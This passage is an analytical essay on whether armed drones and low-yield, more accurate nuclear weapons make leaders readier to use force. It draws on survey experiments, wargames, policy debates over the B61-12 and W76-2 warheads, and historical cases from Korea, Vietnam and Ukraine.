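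Survey experiments can separate the two changes by describing an attack to randomly chosen groups of people and altering one detail at a time. In one of several experiments by Walsh and Schulzke, 1,000 American adults imagined they were the secretary of defense, and each chose five times between two planned attacks. The plans varied at random in the type of force, target, aim, chance of success, likelihood of civilian casualties and opinion of foreign bodies.

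In this survey, people were 7 percentage points less likely to choose an attack that used ground troops instead of a drone. They were only 1 point less likely to choose one that used a crewed aircraft, a difference that could be due to chance. A high likelihood of civilian casualties, compared with a low one, made them 16 points less likely to choose an attack, and a high chance of success made them 18 points more likely. Respondents therefore gave more weight to avoiding civilian casualties and to success, which control of effect and reliability provide, than to the operator's safety.

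A second experiment described a plan to attack al-Qaeda bases in Yemen with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. Again, people supported drones and crewed aircraft about equally. In the nationally representative sample, the odds of stronger support were 28 per cent lower for paratroopers than for drones. The difference in the share of people would be smaller than that figure suggests. If half of one group strongly supported a drone attack, for example, about 42 per cent of the other group would strongly support using paratroopers. People expected drones to be no more successful than the alternatives and no less likely to kill civilians. But they expected fewer American casualties with drones than with paratroopers, which is the most likely reason they preferred drones.

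The clearest test of the two changes is a 2013 experiment, although Walsh and Schulzke designed it to study regret. People read about a planned attack on insurgents in Pakistan. In two versions, one with a drone and one with a crewed aircraft, the weapons were highly accurate and 3 per cent of those killed in similar attacks had been civilians. In the other two, aircraft dropped less accurate bombs, and the civilian share was 35 or 50 per cent.

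On a scale from 1 (strongly approve) to 4 (strongly disapprove), the average rating was 2.36 for the drone and 2.32 for the equally precise crewed aircraft, compared with 3.01 and 3.14 for the two less precise attacks. Precision moved the average from disapproval to mild approval, while removing the pilot made no difference. This is good evidence that control of effect increases public support for a strike, at least when a news story tells people how precise the weapon is.

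The same experiment also showed a drawback of precision. All participants then learned that the attack had killed the insurgents and some civilians. Satisfaction fell by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale among people who had read about the drone, and hardly changed among those who had expected less precision. The drone group also favoured higher compensation for the victims' families, by very roughly $2,500 to $3,000. Some of the difference in satisfaction may arise because satisfaction had less room to fall among people who disliked the plan from the start. Even so, the result fits Murray's account of guided bombs, in which each civilian death does more political damage as weapons improve.

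Another experiment varied how well the planners used a drone's precision. Support for the strike was lower when the planners could not be sure that all the victims would be combatants. This uncertainty affected support more than whether the insurgents had attacked the United States or only planned to attack an ally. Support also fell when people read that the strike would violate international law.

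### Do drones make people ignore the alternatives?

If drones make force tempting, people should support drone attacks even when a peaceful or less violent option would work. Walsh and Schulzke tested this with a story about an American plan to use drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops to help Iraqi troops defend a strategically important bridge. Half the readers learned that the alternatives to American intervention, such as dropping weapons to the Iraqis, were likely to work, and the other half learned that they were unlikely to.

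Support for using force fell by 10 to 20 per cent when there were good alternatives, whichever type of force the story described. The fall was largest for ground troops and smallest for crewed aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke had reasoned that if drones created a moral hazard, people who read about them would be indifferent to the alternatives. They conclude that critics overstate the danger.

The result rules out complete indifference, but drones could make force more likely without it. In the simple decision model, a leader who sees fewer drawbacks to strikes will order more of them, while still preferring a good alternative to a poor one. Stronger evidence against the fear that drones encourage force is that overall support was roughly the same for all three kinds of attack. But with about 380 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, which can matter when a government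 considers many strikes.

### Officers were much readier to send a drone

Military officers may respond differently from the public because they have to plan for losses. In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) asked 78 officers at two American military colleges whether they would recommend attacking a hostile state's chemical weapons plant. He varied only the force involved. Every version gave a moderate chance of success and a 50 per cent chance that the enemy would attack the American force. He put the same question to 303 members of the public, and later asked another 1,609 whether they approved of the plan, this time also varying the chance of success.

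| Group and answer | Ground troops | Crewed bomber | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers who would launch | 8% | 31% | 63% |
| First public sample, would launch | 61% | 52% | 57% |
| Second public sample, approve, low chance of success | 16% | 20% | 40% |
| Second public sample, approve, high chance of success | 53% | 61% | 77% |

Two of the 25 officers offered ground troops would have launched the attack, compared with 17 of the 27 offered a drone. A third of the drone group gave the low risk to American forces as their reason. Some officers who rejected the bomber suggested a drone or a cruise missile instead. These answers come close to showing that drones lead to attacks that would not otherwise happen, which military records rarely show. But the groups were small, and the true gap could be much narrower. Because the scenario held the chance of success constant, it provides evidence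 about the effect of the pilot's safety but little about the effect of control.

In Lin-Greenberg's second public sample, people clearly preferred drones to crewed bombers, whereas Walsh and Schulzke found almost no difference. The most likely explanation is that the two studies described different enemies. In Walsh and Schulzke's Yemen story, the militants were thought to have no weapons that could hit an aircraft, so a pilot was already fairly safe. Lin-Greenberg described an attack on a state that might well shoot back. His first public sample does not fit this explanation, since the differences there were small enough to be due to chance.

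The chance of success again mattered more than the type of force. Raising that chance from low to high added about 37 percentage points to approval of a drone attack, while replacing ground troops with a drone added about 24. More people approved of a ground attack that would probably succeed than of a drone attack that would probably fail. A reliable weapon could therefore increase support for force even if using it put soldiers in danger.

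### More confrontations, but less retaliation

Lin-Greenberg argues that drones lead states to start more military operations but make each one less likely to grow into a larger conflict. When an enemy shoots down a drone, no pilot is killed or captured, so the government that lost it faces less public demand for revenge.

His opening example is Russia's response to two losses in 2015. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia denied losing any aircraft. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet and a pilot died. Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, attacked a Turkish supply convoy, sent warships to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions. Russia may have reacted much more strongly to the loss of the jet partly because it was the second loss in two months.

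The United States behaved similarly during the Cold War. It generally refused to acknowledge the loss of drones that the Soviet Union or China shot down, but it mobilised forces on a large scale after North Korea downed a Navy reconnaissance plane in 1969. Iran's behaviour illustrates the other half of the theory. It had hundreds of crewed aircraft capable of reconnaissance but rarely sent them into Pakistan. As its drone fleet grew, it began to send drones, and Pakistan shot one down in June 2017 without a serious crisis. Many of these aircraft were on reconnaissance missions, so the cases are better evidence about losing a drone than about firing missiles from one.

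Lin-Greenberg also ran wargames, in which teams of military and national security professionals had to agree on a decision instead of answering alone. In one, they planned American air operations in an invented Central Asian crisis. Intelligence reports suggested that a country called Katunia was training people to attack its neighbour's oil facilities and an air base used by American forces. Katunia had moved air defences to the border and threatened aircraft that approached. The teams considered whether to send a drone or a crewed aircraft. In other games, teams considered how to respond to a shoot-down. He finds that the wargames, the surveys and histories of American and Israeli drone use together strongly support both halves of his theory.

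If drones make confrontations more frequent but each one less likely to escalate, their effect on major conflict depends on the relative size of the two changes. Suppose drones raised the number of confrontations from 10 to 20 and cut the chance that each one escalates from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. The expected number of escalations would fall from 1 to 0.8. If the chance fell only to 6 per cent, the expected number would rise to 1.2. People living where the strikes land would face more strikes in both cases.

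Whether drones reduce retaliation also depends on which side suffers the loss. A government may ignore the loss of its own drone, but a drone's missile kills people just as a jet's does. Lin-Greenberg's argument therefore best explains restraint by the side that owns the drone, and offers little reason to expect it from the side under attack.

### Are cheap threats believable?

A state might also benefit from threatening to use drones, although such threats might seem unconvincing because the state risks so little by using them. Theorists have traditionally held that a threat is more convincing when a government shows that it will accept losses, as it does by sending troops to a border.

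The political scientist Amy Zegart argues the opposite. Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* reports that she surveyed 259 experienced foreign officers studying at two American military colleges between 2015 and 2017. She argues that in a long war, a government's willingness to keep fighting matters more than its willingness to start. A state that loses no pilots can fight for years, so its threat to continue is believable. Precise punishment may also frighten an enemy more because it is more certain.

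Credible threats could reduce the use of force if opponents gave way. But Zegart describes a case in which the state with drones loses almost nothing by fighting and its target loses a great deal. In Fearon's bargaining model, a state in that position demands more, which can raise the risk of war. Threats backed by drones could therefore win more concessions and still lead to more fighting.

Her conclusions apply to future drones that can survive air defences, and to targets without armed drones of their own. The officers' views are relevant because many of these officers may one day advise governments that face such threats. But an officer risks nothing by calling a threat convincing in a survey, while a government that gives way to one may lose territory or power.

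### From survey answers to real decisions

The respondents in these experiments knew that the attacks were invented, so none of them was actually deciding to kill. Most read a short description that stated the chance of success or civilian harm. Real leaders receive uncertain estimates from advisers who disagree, and they can delay or ask for another plan. The officers in Lin-Greenberg's study advise on such decisions but seldom make the most important ones.

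Public opinion also limits leaders only loosely. A president can act against it and hope that a quick success will change people's minds. Walsh and Schulzke point out that initial support for a war may collapse once casualties mount, as it did in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. Drones could matter more later in a war than at the start, because they let a country prolong a campaign without more deaths on its own side. A survey about a single planned attack would not measure this effect.

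The public surveys may also understate the effect on leaders, because many studies suggest that politicians and generals believe the public is less tolerant of military deaths than it really is. A president who expects voters to punish the loss of any pilot will feel freer to use force with a drone, even if the voters would have accepted a crewed raid. The officers' strong preference for drones is consistent with this, though the survey cannot show whether they were thinking about voters or their colleagues' lives.

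The experiments are most convincing on how people weigh different factors. They consistently found that civilian harm and the chance of success affect support for using force at least as much as the risk to soldiers does. They can't show how many strikes in Pakistan or Yemen would not have happened without drones.

### The moral-hazard argument

Kaag and Kreps call the ethical problem a moral hazard, a term from insurance. People with insurance may take less care because someone else will pay for the damage. In war, the deaths of soldiers force leaders to seek public consent and answer for their mistakes. Drones remove that pressure, while the people under attack still face the danger. Leaders may then authorise strikes that are unjustified or unlikely to achieve anything, because they face so few consequences for being wrong.

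One reply is that objecting to drones because they reduce the risk to soldiers would mean objecting to almost any protection for them. Body armour also makes fighting less dangerous for the side that wears it, and few people think an army should send troops out without it. Ward (2019), in *RPA Ethics*, makes a similar comparison with handguns, which let soldiers fight from a safer distance. He also quotes the philosopher Bradley Strawser, who argues that anyone doing a justified but dangerous task deserves protection where it is possible. On that view, a state that can use a drone in place of a pilot has a duty to do so.

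Strawser assumes that the task is justified, while the moral-hazard argument is about whether leaders will choose justified tasks, so both arguments can be true. A commander may owe her pilots the safest aircraft available for a raid that her government would never have ordered if pilots had been at risk. The comparison with body armour is also limited, because armour reduces the danger to soldiers while a drone removes nearly all of it. Ward, a US Air Force officer who defends drones, accepts the moral-hazard concern as valid and recommends publishing civilian casualties and strengthening oversight by Congress.

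A stronger reply is that fear of casualties also prevents justified uses of force. Governments sometimes stand by during a massacre because they are unwilling to lose soldiers. In 2011 the United States used drones in Libya as part of an intervention that American officials believed would stop Muammar Gaddafi's forces from killing civilians. If danger prevents some justified interventions, reducing the risk to soldiers will lead to some good uses of force as well as bad ones. The moral-hazard argument then depends on the bad uses doing more harm than the good ones prevent, and the surveys do not provide evidence of that.

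The argument is also weaker against precision than against the pilot's safety, because a strike that would be wrong with a crude bomb may be justifiable with a precise one that puts bystanders in less danger. But precision helps only if the operator has chosen the right person. In Pakistan's tribal areas, many men with no link to the insurgents carried weapons and travelled in groups for safety, so a signature strike could hit its target exactly and still kill the wrong people.

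## Why are smaller, more accurate nuclear weapons said to be more usable?

When strategists call a smaller nuclear weapon "more usable", they mean that a leader would be more willing to order its use, or that an enemy would believe this. Designers can reduce how much of a city a nuclear weapon destroys and how much radioactive dust it spreads, though none can destroy one building and leave the next standing, as a guided bomb can. In the simple decision model, the leader expects the consequences of using the smaller weapon to be less severe. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the claim is about decisions that no leader has yet had to make with these weapons.

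The yield of a nuclear weapon is the energy of its explosion, usually given in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). There is no agreed limit for a "low" yield. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, uses 20 kilotons or less (*The Flawed Push For New Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*), while a 1993 US law used 5. The Hiroshima bomb, at about 15 kilotons, would count as low-yield by Kristensen's definition.

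### How accuracy allows a smaller explosion

A nuclear explosion destroys a bunker or missile silo only if the blast pressure reaching it is high enough. Let R be the greatest distance at which a warhead can destroy the target. The explosion's energy spreads through a volume, so R grows with the cube root of the yield, and doubling R takes eight times the yield.

If a weapon's misses scatter evenly around the aim point, the chance that it lands close enough to destroy the target is

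P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

where CEP is the circular error probable, the same measure of accuracy as for guided bombs. When R equals the CEP, P is 50 per cent. When R is twice the CEP, P is about 94 per cent. Only the ratio matters, so if engineers halve the CEP, R can also halve without any loss in the chance of success. The warhead then needs only one-eighth of the yield.

The numbers below are invented but realistic for a very strong bunker.

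| CEP | Yield | R | Chance of destroying the target | Area of equal blast damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 100 kilotons | 200 m | 94% | 100% |
| 50 m | 12.5 kilotons | 100 m | 94% | 25% |
| 25 m | 1.6 kilotons | 50 m | 94% | 6% |

The last column shows that harm falls more slowly than yield. The smallest warhead has one sixty-fourth of the yield of the largest but flattens one-sixteenth of the area. The formula assumes that the weapon works and that its owner knows where the target is. If one warhead in ten fails, a warhead's chance of destroying its target can't exceed 90 per cent, however accurate it is.

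Planners can also use better accuracy to destroy more targets at the same yield. Physics Today's *The US doesn’t need new low-yield nuclear weapons* (2019) describes a new targeting component fitted to US 100-kiloton W76 submarine warheads. The component made a single warhead much more likely to destroy a Russian missile in its silo, so planners could aim the second warheads assigned to those silos at other targets. In that case, better control over the weapon's effect made the arsenal more threatening without making any explosion smaller.

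### Why height matters for fallout

The height of an explosion affects fallout as much as the yield does. If the fireball touches the ground, it vaporises soil and buildings and carries them upwards, where they mix with the bomb's radioactive remains. The heavier particles fall back within hours and can kill people far downwind. If the weapon explodes high enough that the fireball doesn't touch the ground, the radioactive particles are much finer. Most stay in the air for weeks or longer and lose much of their radioactivity before they come down over a wide area.

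By a common rule of thumb, a 100-kiloton weapon must explode at least 350 metres above the ground to avoid heavy local fallout, and a 5-kiloton weapon about 100 metres. The bunker in the table would survive a 100-kiloton explosion more than 200 metres away, so an attacker would have to set the weapon off too low to avoid heavy fallout. The smaller warheads in the table would also have to explode too low to avoid it, but they would produce much less radioactive material.

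Targets that are easier to destroy allow a wider choice of weapons. Keay and Peters (2025), in *Learning to Love the Bomb?*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, cite a calculation that a 5-kiloton warhead with a CEP of 50 metres could destroy a hardened shelter for mobile missiles without significant fallout. They add that most nuclear-armed countries already have shorter-range missiles that accurate. A bomb that burrows into the ground before exploding sends more of its energy into a deeply buried bunker, but it also throws up radioactive soil.

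### Battlefield weapons and Kissinger's case for limited war

In the 1950s, the United States threatened to answer even a limited Soviet attack with massive nuclear retaliation. Henry Kissinger, then a scholar at Harvard, argued in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957) that this threat would stop being credible once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, because a president facing a small act of aggression would have to choose between national suicide and giving way. Kissinger wanted a third choice, which included limited nuclear war with smaller weapons. He believed such a war could stay limited if the opponent knew that its national survival was not at stake (quoted in Keay and Peters).

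The U.S. Army and its allies already had nuclear artillery, and the weapons then became smaller. The Davy Crockett, which the Army fielded in 1961, fired a warhead with the explosive force of about 20 tons of TNT from a launcher that fit on a jeep. By the late 1960s, the United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe.

Critics answered that two armies fighting with nuclear weapons would have no obvious place to stop. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that both sides could easily recognise the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, whereas any limit on the size of nuclear weapons would be arbitrary. But Keay and Peters also quote him in support of their case, because he doubted that a regional nuclear war would inevitably become worldwide. These views are compatible, since the line can be valuable even if crossing it does not always lead to worldwide war.

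Kissinger moved away from his proposal within a few years and gave more weight to conventional forces, partly because American commanders and their allies could not agree on how to keep a nuclear war limited. Ford (2020), writing as acting head of arms control at the US State Department, defended new low-yield weapons in *Strengthening Deterrence and Reducing Nuclear Risks*. But he accepted that Cold War weapons near the front had deterred little, that enemy troops could have overrun them, and that they might have caused a loss of control in wartime.

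### The neutron bomb and the ban on small warheads

The neutron bomb was a small thermonuclear warhead, typically of about a kiloton, designed to release more of its energy as neutrons. The neutrons could pass through armour and kill a tank crew at distances where the blast would leave most buildings standing. Supporters argued that NATO could use it to stop a Soviet tank attack on West Germany without destroying the towns it was defending, which made the threat to fire more believable. Opponents said that, for the same reason, NATO leaders would be more willing to start a nuclear war. The Soviet government mocked it as a weapon that killed people and spared property.

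President Jimmy Carter put off production of the neutron bomb in 1978 after West German leaders hesitated to accept it. Ronald Reagan ordered its production in 1981, but the United States kept the warheads at home instead of deploying them in Europe. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush withdrew almost all American battlefield nuclear weapons from service.

Kristensen recounts that in the early 1990s, officials from the American nuclear laboratories promoted new weapons for regional wars, called "mini-nukes" and "micro-nukes". Congress responded in 1993 by banning research and development that could lead to a new warhead of less than 5 kilotons. The law's supporters feared that such weapons would blur the line between nuclear and conventional war. They wanted to keep the threshold for nuclear use high by preventing the development of less destructive weapons.

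Congress repealed the ban in 2003 at the request of George W. Bush's administration, but still required its approval before engineers could develop such a warhead. The administration said that the ban discouraged useful research, and that enemies with buried stores of chemical or biological weapons might not believe that the United States would use large warheads against them. Opponents repeated that a president should not have a nuclear weapon that seemed easy to use. No new warhead was built after the repeal, because Congress stopped funding the bunker-busting bomb that the administration wanted.

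### The B61-12 and what the generals said

The B61 is an American nuclear bomb dropped from aircraft, and its crews can choose from several yields. The latest version, the B61-12, has a tail kit that steers it towards the target. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* (2026), the programme cost about $8 billion, and the first B61-12s probably reached Europe in December 2022. They replaced older bombs that could not steer, so by the calculation above, a smaller explosion now gives the same chance of success.

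In a 2015 television interview, General James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, asked whether a lower yield and less fallout would make the B61-12 bomb more usable in the eyes of some president. He answered that "it likely could be more usable". Kristensen reports this in *General Cartwright Confirms B61-12 Bomb "Could Be More Useable"* and also cites General Norton Schwartz, a former head of the Air Force, in support. But in the remarks Kristensen quotes, Schwartz says only that the military wanted better accuracy and lower yield, not that a president would be more likely to order an attack.

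Cartwright's statement is good evidence that an experienced commander found the argument plausible. It is weaker evidence about what presidents would do, because he was retired and gave a cautious answer about an unnamed leader. He had also called for deep cuts in nuclear weapons.

Kristensen quotes General Robert Kehler, then head of Strategic Command, as saying that the military wanted lower yields to reduce collateral damage if a president ever had to use the weapons. As with guided bombs, a lower estimate of harm to civilians can make an attack lawful. Kristensen concludes that planners seem to be looking for a way around legal limits. A more generous reading is that they want to obey the law if nuclear weapons ever have to be used. Either way, lower yields allow attacks that the law would otherwise forbid.

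The United States has kept large bombs alongside the B61-12. In 2023 the Biden administration announced another version, the B61-13, with a yield of about 360 kilotons, for use against stronger targets and those spread over a large area.

### A small warhead for submarines

The most detailed debate about usability concerns the W76-2, a warhead for the Trident missiles that American submarines carry. Engineers removed or disabled the more powerful second stage of an existing warhead, which reduced its yield from about 100 kilotons to an estimated 8. The Trump administration proposed the W76-2 in its 2018 public statement of nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review. In 2019, Democrats in the House of Representatives tried to block funding for its deployment, but the final defence law included $19.6 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Low-Yield, Submarine-Launched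 Nuclear Warhead* (2020). The Navy deployed the warhead at the end of 2019, and the government announced the deployment in February 2020. The Arms Control Association estimates that there are about 25.

Supporters of the low-yield W76-2 warhead imagine a war in Europe that Russia is losing. Russia explodes one or two small nuclear weapons and threatens to use more unless NATO withdraws. If the American president could reply only with large warheads, the reply would be far out of proportion and would invite an attack on American cities, so he might well do nothing. If Russian leaders expect that, they have a reason to use the first weapon, or even to start the war. Supporters say the W76-2 removes that reason by making a small reply believable, and so raises Russia's threshold for using nuclear weapons.

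The United States already had low-yield bombs and cruise missiles, but they all depended on aircraft. According to the State Department paper that Ford introduced, air defences might shoot the aircraft down, or Russia might destroy them on the ground. Crews also need time to load the weapons. A submarine at sea is hard to find, and its missile arrives quickly and is very hard to stop. Launching it also doesn't require an ally's permission, unlike using bombs stored on the ally's territory.

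Critics doubt that there was a gap in American low-yield options. Kristensen counted more than 1,000 American warheads with low-yield settings before the W76-2 entered service. He also quotes General John Hyten, who took over Strategic Command in 2016 and said he was surprised by how many flexible options its war plans already contained. Critics found little evidence that Russian leaders thought the United States would not retaliate because its warheads were too large. If Russian leaders did believe this, critics argue, the United States could correct them by restating its commitment to its allies. Critics also think Russia would be more likely to use nuclear weapons out of fear of defeat by stronger conventional forces than in a calculated attempt to exploit a gap in American options.

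Another objection is that a smaller threatened punishment may deter less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an enemy would gain 10 from a limited nuclear strike if America did not reply, and lose 80 if America replied with a large warhead. If America has only large warheads and the enemy sees a 10 per cent chance of a reply, the strike is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1 to the enemy, so it attacks. A reply with a small warhead would reduce the enemy's loss to 30. If the enemy now sees a 40 per cent chance of a reply, the strike is worth −6 and it holds back. If it sees only a 20 per cent chance, the strike is worth 2, which makes an attack more attractive than when America had only large warheads.

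The State Department paper argues that the United States need not answer a small attack with a small one, because it keeps all its other weapons and does not promise to respond in kind. This is a fair response to the calculation, but it weakens the original argument. If Russian leaders already thought the president might use large warheads after a small attack, they had less reason to believe in the gap.

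Critics worry most that a country's officials may consider using a less destructive nuclear weapon in a war that they would otherwise have fought with conventional weapons or tried to end. James Mattis, the defense secretary when the administration proposed the warhead, told Congress that any use of a nuclear weapon would be "a strategic game-changer" (Gaulkin, 2019, *Say WHAT?*). Supporters reply that the United States had many small nuclear weapons during the Cold War and never used them.

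In *Critiquing the State Department's Nuclear Posture Clarification* (2020), nuclear policy scholar George Perkovich takes a position between the two. He largely accepts that low-yield weapons are better than high-yield ones, because they would kill fewer people and are easier to reconcile with the laws of war. But he asks which targets the W76-2 warhead is for, and why other low-yield weapons could not threaten them. Without an answer, he writes, outsiders cannot judge whether the warhead would calm a crisis or make it worse. He also argues that if low-yield weapons deter so well, the United States and Russia should negotiate deep cuts in their high-yield ones.

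### Can an enemy tell that the warhead is small?

Russia's early-warning system can detect the launch of a Trident missile and estimate where it is heading, but it cannot measure the yield of the warhead. Each missile can carry up to eight warheads and normally carries four or five. Russian leaders would have only minutes to decide whether they faced one small explosion or several large ones. Critics call this the discrimination problem, and fear that Russia would assume the larger attack and launch a full attack of its own before the missile landed. The attacker's control over the size of the explosion would then fail to limit the war, because Russia would not know that the explosion was going to be small.

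The State Department paper gives three replies. The first is that Russia cannot tell the yield of a bomb or cruise missile carried by an American aircraft either. This is true, but Perkovich remarks that it sounds more like an argument for disarmament than for another weapon of ambiguous yield.

The second reply is that American officials told Russia about the W76-2, and that the New START treaty let Russia check how many warheads the missiles carried. This reply is now much weaker. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) note in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023 and that the treaty expired in February 2026.

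The third is that Russia would have no reason to start an all-out war over one missile. A single Trident could not destroy Russia's nuclear forces, many of which move around on land, so Russian leaders could wait and see where it landed. Perkovich finds this persuasive. The Congressional Research Service adds that Britain already carries low-yield warheads on the same type of missile, and that nobody had claimed this would confuse Russia.

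The third reply is strong in the case the State Department describes, in which Russia has already used a small nuclear weapon and expects a limited response. It is weaker if the United States fires first, a possibility Physics Today raises, or fires several missiles at once, because Russian leaders would then have less reason to assume restraint. The discrimination problem therefore discourages using the W76-2 first more than using it in retaliation, and a president who understood this might be less tempted by the weapon than critics fear.

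### The usability paradox

The Harvard Nuclear Study Group's *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983) describes the underlying problem as a "usability paradox". Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if an enemy thinks their owner might use them, but weapons that are too easy to use may start the war they are supposed to prevent.

Supporters and critics of small warheads both think that a president would be more willing to fire a small warhead than a large one. The supporters' argument depends on this, because otherwise the enemy would have no reason to find the threat more believable. The two sides disagree about whether the more believable threat would make the enemy cautious enough to offset the president's greater willingness to fire.

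Suppose that in a severe crisis there is a 4 per cent chance that the enemy will use nuclear weapons first and a 1 per cent chance that the United States will. If a new warhead lowers the enemy figure to 2 per cent and raises the American figure to 2 per cent, the total chance of first use falls from 5 per cent to 4. If it instead raises the American figure to 4 per cent, the total rises to 6. Nobody knows the real figures, and wargames, surveys and the record since 1945 offer only indirect evidence.

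The ideal deterrent would be easy to use in reply and hard to use first. A smaller yield can't provide this, because it makes both easier. The weapon's location can help. A commander with nuclear artillery near the front may feel pressure to fire before the enemy captures it, while a submarine crew can wait. Ford uses this difference to defend the W76-2. This is one of his better arguments, because it separates the new warhead from the Cold War weapons he criticises. Rules and coded locks that control who can fire the weapon may also help.

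### What the United States and Russia have now

A Spanish summary of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' latest count of American warheads, *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026), gives a total of about 3,700. Of these, 1,770 are deployed, including 100 tactical bombs. "Tactical" or "non-strategic" weapons usually have a shorter range, for use within one region, and often a lower yield. *Flexible Response 2.0* (Peters and Keay, 2026) puts the number of American bombs in Europe at 150. Both bomb counts are uncertain because the locations are secret.

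Russia has many more non-strategic warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate about 1,794, though with low confidence, and US Strategic Command gives "up to 2,000". Many are decades old, and their launchers can also carry conventional warheads. Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that Russia normally keeps the nuclear warheads on the launchers. Five years ago, Strategic Command predicted a significant increase that has not happened. In April 2026, Gebara (2026) told Congress that Russia was modernising these weapons and training crews in Belarus to handle them.

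Russia also broadened its stated conditions for nuclear use in 2024. Its 2020 policy allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the state. The 2024 policy requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Kristensen and colleagues say that the change could mean a lower threshold for nuclear use, but that outsiders do not know whether Russia has changed its military plans.

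| | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| B61-12 guided bomb | Conversion programme complete; bombs probably in Europe since 2022 |
| W76-2 submarine warhead | About 25 in service |
| Nuclear sea-launched cruise missile | In development; a limited number due by September 2032, initial operational capability by 2034 |
| Two further non-strategic weapons | Proposed by a Senate committee in June 2026 |
| Russian non-strategic warheads | About 1,800 to 2,000 |

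The United States retired its previous nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile after 2010, and the first Trump administration proposed a successor in 2018. President Biden cancelled the successor, but Congress restored it. The Pentagon and the agency that builds warheads expect to spend $14.4 billion on it over the next five years. Supporters say that attack submarines could carry it close to a region in crisis without relying on vulnerable air bases. Unlike the Trident missile, it would have no version with a large strategic warhead, though an enemy could still mistake a conventional cruise missile for a nuclear one.

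Some want to go further. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law in June that would authorise two new non-strategic weapons. Peters and Keay propose sending another 100 to 150 weapons to Europe, possibly to bases in Poland and Finland. In support, they write that NATO "lacks usable options", though critics use the word "usable" as a warning.

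Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August 2026 that a review of nuclear forces was looking for "rationally employable, limited options", and worried that political leaders would refuse to use the large weapons (Liang, 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*). Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told reporters that more regional weapons would raise the threshold for an enemy. In November, Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley wrote to the defense secretary that leaders might see lower-yield weapons as more usable, and called them "the gateway drug to nuclear destruction" (Common Dreams, *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy*).

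Neither Colby nor Correll made clear whether the new weapons would be used only in response to a nuclear attack. American policy allows first use in extreme circumstances, and some analysts want plans for using tactical nuclear weapons to stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If China had used only conventional weapons, the United States would be starting the nuclear war, and the argument that a small warhead fills a gap in its ability to respond would not apply.

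## Would smaller nuclear weapons in fact be used more readily?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Over the following decades, the United States and the Soviet Union built thousands of low-yield nuclear weapons and trained soldiers to fire them. If a smaller explosion were enough to overcome a leader's reluctance, some leader would probably have used one of these weapons by now.

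The record of non-use is much weaker evidence against a more modest claim, that small weapons turn a low risk of nuclear use into a somewhat higher one. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use would be about 44 per cent. If small weapons had doubled the risk to 2 per cent, the chance would still be about 19 per cent. Testing this claim requires other evidence, from wars in which leaders considered using nuclear weapons and from wargames and surveys.

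### Korea, Vietnam and Ukraine

In November 1950, after a Chinese offensive drove back American troops in Korea, President Harry Truman told reporters that his government was actively considering using the atomic bomb. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days to argue against it. In February 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower suggested that the area around Kaesong, where enemy troops had gathered, would make a good target for tactical nuclear weapons. General J. Lawton Collins, the Army's chief of staff, doubted this because enemy troops had dug in along a wide front, which made them poor targets, while the ports that supplied the American forces would be ideal targets if the Soviet Union responded with nuclear weapons. An armistice ended the fighting that July.

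The most careful analysis of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam came from JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise the Pentagon. Four of them, including the physicists Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, wrote *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* in 1967. Dyson later said they had been alarmed to hear a senior military figure suggest using a nuclear weapon now and then to keep the enemy guessing. The four scientists argued mainly on military grounds. Enemy troops moved in small groups under forest cover, so each weapon would achieve little, and replacing the bombing of North Vietnam's supply routes would take about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year. American forces depended on a few large bases, so the United States would have far more to lose if the Soviet Union or China gave the enemy small nuclear weapons. The scientists concluded that nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage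 even if only the United States used them.

A year later, General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, began planning for the possible use of nuclear weapons to defend the besieged Marine base at Khe Sanh. In his memoirs he argued that few civilians lived nearby, so few would have died. This is the reasoning that critics of small weapons fear. But Westmoreland did not have the authority to order a nuclear strike. President Lyndon Johnson did, and Johnson, whose concern was a wider war with China, had the planning stopped.

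In the autumn of 2022, Russian troops retreated in north-eastern Ukraine, and others risked being trapped near Kherson. American officials told reporters that senior Russian commanders had discussed, without President Vladimir Putin, when and how Russia might use a tactical nuclear weapon. The United States warned Russia of catastrophic consequences, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed nuclear threats. In October, Putin said a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense. Outsiders can't tell which of these considerations mattered most, because the Russian records are closed. The army also withdrew from Kherson largely intact, so Russian leaders may never have had to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

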